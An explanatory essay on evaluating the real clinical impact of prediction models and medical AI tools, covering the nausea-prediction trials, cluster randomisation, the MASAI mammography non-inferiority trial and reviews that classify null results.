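
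Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee benefit. If doctors already recognise high-risk patients and treat them accordingly, the second row of the table is zero however well the model predicts.

### A model for nausea after surgery

About a third or more of surgical patients feel sick or vomit after a general anaesthetic, and several cheap drugs reduce the risk. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) describe two tests they ran of a model that predicts this risk, both in the same Dutch hospital. They had adjusted the model to local patients before the tests, and its c statistic was 0.68.

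The first test was a randomised trial of 79 anaesthetists. Half of them saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen during the operation, without advice on what to do. The others worked as usual. The final analysis covered 11,613 patients and 57 of the anaesthetists, because the rest had treated few patients or none.

Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risks gave more preventive treatment, especially to high-risk patients. But 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting within 24 hours, compared with 43% of patients whose anaesthetists did not see them. After adjusting for predicted risk, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.10.

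Relative to 43%, that interval runs from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about two. The investigators designed the trial to detect a fall of ten points, and the result is strong evidence against a benefit of that size, but it does not rule out a benefit of two or three points.

A fall of two percentage points in the rate of nausea may be all that anyone should have expected. The published rate ratio of 2.0 for preventive treatments isn't an average over all patients, because it comes from a regression that lets the effect vary with predicted risk. The raw percentages imply that patients received about 0.75 treatments each when the anaesthetist saw the risks and 0.66 when they didn't. When the anaesthetist saw the risks, low-risk patients received slightly fewer treatments, and the riskiest tenth received about 1.5 instead of 1.0. If each treatment cuts the risk of nausea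 by a quarter, as the investigators assumed, these changes would lower the overall rate by about two points. The trial's result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the model had no effect as it is if the model lowered the rate by two points.

The treatments may also have worked less well than assumed. Previous trials of the drugs had often studied selected high-risk patients, such as women having keyhole surgery. In the riskiest tenth of patients, the extra half a treatment should have lowered the rate from 69% to about 60%, but it fell only to 68%. In the next tenth it fell from 64% to 58%, about as much as expected. These groups were small and their results differed, so they don't show whether the treatments worked less well than assumed.

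The predictions had increased preventive treatment without reducing nausea, so Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) examined how the predictions influenced doctors' decisions. For *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, they interviewed eight doctors and surveyed all 57 in the trial. The doctors did not consider nausea a top priority. They mostly decided on prevention by intuition and found it hard to use a percentage. They also pointed out that the model didn't weigh the drugs' benefits against their risks. Doctors in the comparison group already gave more preventive treatment to higher-risk patients without the model, which left less for it to improve.

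The researchers then showed the predicted risk again, this time with a treatment recommendation. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares 1,483 patients treated before and after this change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs, and the odds of nausea fell by 40% overall (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.43 to 0.83) and by 55% in high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45).

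If that result is right, anyone who had discarded the model after the first trial would have made a mistake. The second study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed between the two periods. Of its 42 attending doctors, 34 had been randomised in the first study and had since received its results, which could have persuaded them to prescribe more. Uncontrolled studies have made other prediction tools look too good. For pressure ulcers, *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* found that the only studies suggesting a benefit to patients were non-randomised and probably at high risk of bias. But in the second nausea study, prescribing changed most and nausea fell most in the same high-risk patients, which is harder to explain by a general change over time.

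### Why 12,000 patients counted as about 2,300

Kappen's team randomised doctors because a doctor who sees the risks for some patients may start to treat all patients differently. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. *Prediction models for clustered data*, which analyses 1,642 surgical patients treated by 19 anaesthetists, shows how much outcomes can differ between doctors. The share of patients with nausea ranged from 29% to 47% for the middle half of the anaesthetists.

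Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between doctors. A trial that randomises doctors needs more patients than one that randomises patients, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the average number of patients per doctor. The investigators expected 175 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a factor of 18.4. They would have needed 295 patients per group if they had randomised patients, so they planned for 5,430.

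The correlation turned out to be only 0.02. With 204 patients per doctor, the factor was about 5, so the 11,613 patients carried roughly as much information as 2,300 randomised individually. (Adjusting for predicted risk recovers some of the loss.) Following the same 57 doctors for twice as long would have raised that figure only to about 2,550, and no number of patients could have raised it above 2,850 without more doctors. Doubling the number of doctors, with 204 patients each, would have raised it to about 4,600.

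Randomising few doctors also makes chance differences between the groups more likely. Patients in the group with the model had an average predicted risk of 37%, compared with 39% in the other group. The raw nausea rates showed the same two-percentage-point gap, so the model may not have caused any of that difference.

The same caution applies to a trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model that advises primary care clinicians. ReachMD reports that the trial included more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, and that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Even if the patients had been independent, the data would be compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 percentage points more. Allowing for clustering would widen that range.

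### A trial designed to rule out harm

Some tools are worth using even if patients do no better, because they save work. A trial of such a tool has to show that patients do not do meaningfully worse. In a *non-inferiority* trial, researchers set the largest harm they would accept, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse. This is like an equivalence test with a limit on only one side.

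MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the best-known recent example. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and helped them detect cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so AI would be non-inferior if the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lay entirely below 1.20.

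| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. (The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.)

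This is much better evidence than a non-significant difference. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the P value would have been about 1, but the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and AI would have failed. If AI made no difference, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in four chance of passing. This trial passed because the AI group happened to do somewhat better, but two more interval cancers in that group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20.

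The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (P = 0.41), but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the researchers had found "significant decreases" in the rate. It presented an absence of harm as a benefit, whereas the usual mistake is to treat a null finding as evidence of no benefit.

The share of cancers found at screening did rise significantly (P = 0.031), but this is an indirect measure of benefit. Judging from the percentages, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Those 80 extra cancers would raise the share found at screening even if the number of interval cancers were the same in both groups, and the AI group had only 11 fewer. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

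Whether 20% is an acceptable margin is a medical judgment. At the interval cancer rate under standard screening, it would allow about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, in exchange for less work for radiologists. The trial didn't measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, its senior author, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", which is a reason to expect no increase in deaths.

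If doctors ignore a tool's output, both groups in a trial receive the same care. A trial looking for a benefit will then probably find none, while a large enough non-inferiority trial will probably show non-inferiority. A non-inferiority result is therefore convincing only if people used the tool. In MASAI, AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so its effect on the screening process did not depend on whether the radiologists trusted it.

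### What recent reviews count as null

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI tools in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. They classed 40 trials as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. The trials ranged in size from 20 participants to 288,832 clinical interactions. Fifteen tested tools for prediction or decision support. The reviewers count 11 of these as positive, three as neutral, one as mixed and one as negative, although these counts add up to 16, not 15.

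"Neutral" covers very different results. In one trial, 31.7% of people at risk of diabetes met the goals of a lifestyle programme with an AI coach, compared with 31.9% with a human coach. The trial was designed to show that the AI coach was non-inferior, and it did. The reviewers classified this result as neutral, but they classified a non-inferior AI programme for back pain as positive.

The reviewers attribute several null results to doctors and dispatchers who ignored alerts. This is plausible for the largest trial, in which clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the system's suggestions for diagnoses missing from patients' records. It is less convincing for a Danish trial of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of arrests with the software and 90.5% without it (P = 0.15). That P value implies a confidence interval from about one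 point worse to nearly eight points better, so the software may have caught most of the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. Another trial gave clinicians a model's predictions of complications after surgery. The c statistic for the clinicians' own predictions of kidney injury was 0.734 with the model's help and 0.688 without it (P = 0.06). The estimated gain is large and the data don't settle whether it is real, yet the reviewers take the result as a sign that risk scores may not help when doctors simply receive them as extra information.

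Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that AI tools "may provide meaningful benefits" that vary with the type of tool and how hospitals use it. The caution is appropriate because counting positive trials is a poor way to combine their results, and unpublished null trials would make the results look too favorable.

Ong, Johnson and Leeson (2026) found a similar proportion in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. Of 31 trials with 1.7 million patients, 22 reported a significant benefit and nine found no significant effect. Most of the benefits were in intermediate measures of care, and the authors stress that evidence on outcomes such as heart attacks remains limited. They report that AI-enhanced electrocardiograms "did not have significant effect" on the detection of heart failure. The pooled risk ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.14, so the tools might reduce detection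 by 30% or might more than double it.

Trials in primary care are often much smaller. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 trials, with a median of 335 participants, and 11 of them had positive main results. A trial of 335 patients has about a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the event rate from 20% to 15%. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools' effectiveness as "limited and inconsistent". We would expect that from a collection of small trials even if many of the tools worked.

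News reports of single trials also differ in how they word a null result. The University of Birmingham wrote that the Kenyan trial "did not show statistically significant difference for patient outcomes", which is accurate but would be more useful with a confidence interval. HealthDay (2026) headlined a Chinese trial of software for managing kidney disease *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes*. The trial randomised 30 primary care centres, and kidney specialists trained the doctors in both groups, so it compared training plus software with training alone. The analysis covered only the first six months of a disease that usually progresses over years.

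### When nobody has run a trial

Most models never reach this stage. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed 109 randomly chosen articles that had presented new models. Researchers later validated the models from 18 of these articles on new patients, and assessed the effect of using the model for only one. Among the 34 articles whose authors answered a survey, 17 had models that doctors had used in practice, though authors whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply. Only four of those 17 had a later external validation, and none had a published assessment of their effects. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that only 27% of 56 models in clinical use had been externally validated.

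The lack of a trial is almost no evidence against a model, and no evidence for it, because useful and useless models alike are rarely tested. Even if researchers tested 2% of useful models and 0.5% of useless ones, the likelihood ratio for an untested model would be about 0.98. Whether to use a model before a trial therefore depends on what else is known and on who should bear the burden of proof.

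Arshi and colleagues advise health workers to avoid models without supporting evidence, or at least to be careful with them. This caution is reasonable because an unhelpful model wastes doctors' time, and even an accurate one can cause harm. Suppose doctors have always sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients usually survive as a result. A model built on their records will correctly predict a low risk of death for them. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can stay on an ordinary ward, those patients will lose the treatment that made their risk low.

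However, a hospital without a model still relies on its doctors' predictions, which usually nobody has tested in a trial either. Kappen and colleagues add that there are far too many models to run a large trial of each. They suggest first estimating a model's benefit from existing evidence on its accuracy, doctors' likely decisions and the treatment's effect, much as the table at the start of this section does. If the estimate is close to zero even on generous assumptions, a trial would waste money.

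We should require stronger evidence for a model when a wrong decision does more harm. A hospital could reasonably use the nausea model after checking it on local patients, since the worst likely result is that some people get a cheap drug they didn't need. A model that leads doctors to withhold treatment, or to have one radiologist read a mammogram instead of two, needs a trial that could detect the harm, with a margin fixed in advance.

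Hospitals that adopt an untested model can still collect evidence as they introduce it. Kappen and colleagues recommend considering a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every department eventually gets the model but starts at a different, randomly chosen time. Researchers compare departments using the model with those still waiting, so they can separate the model's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.
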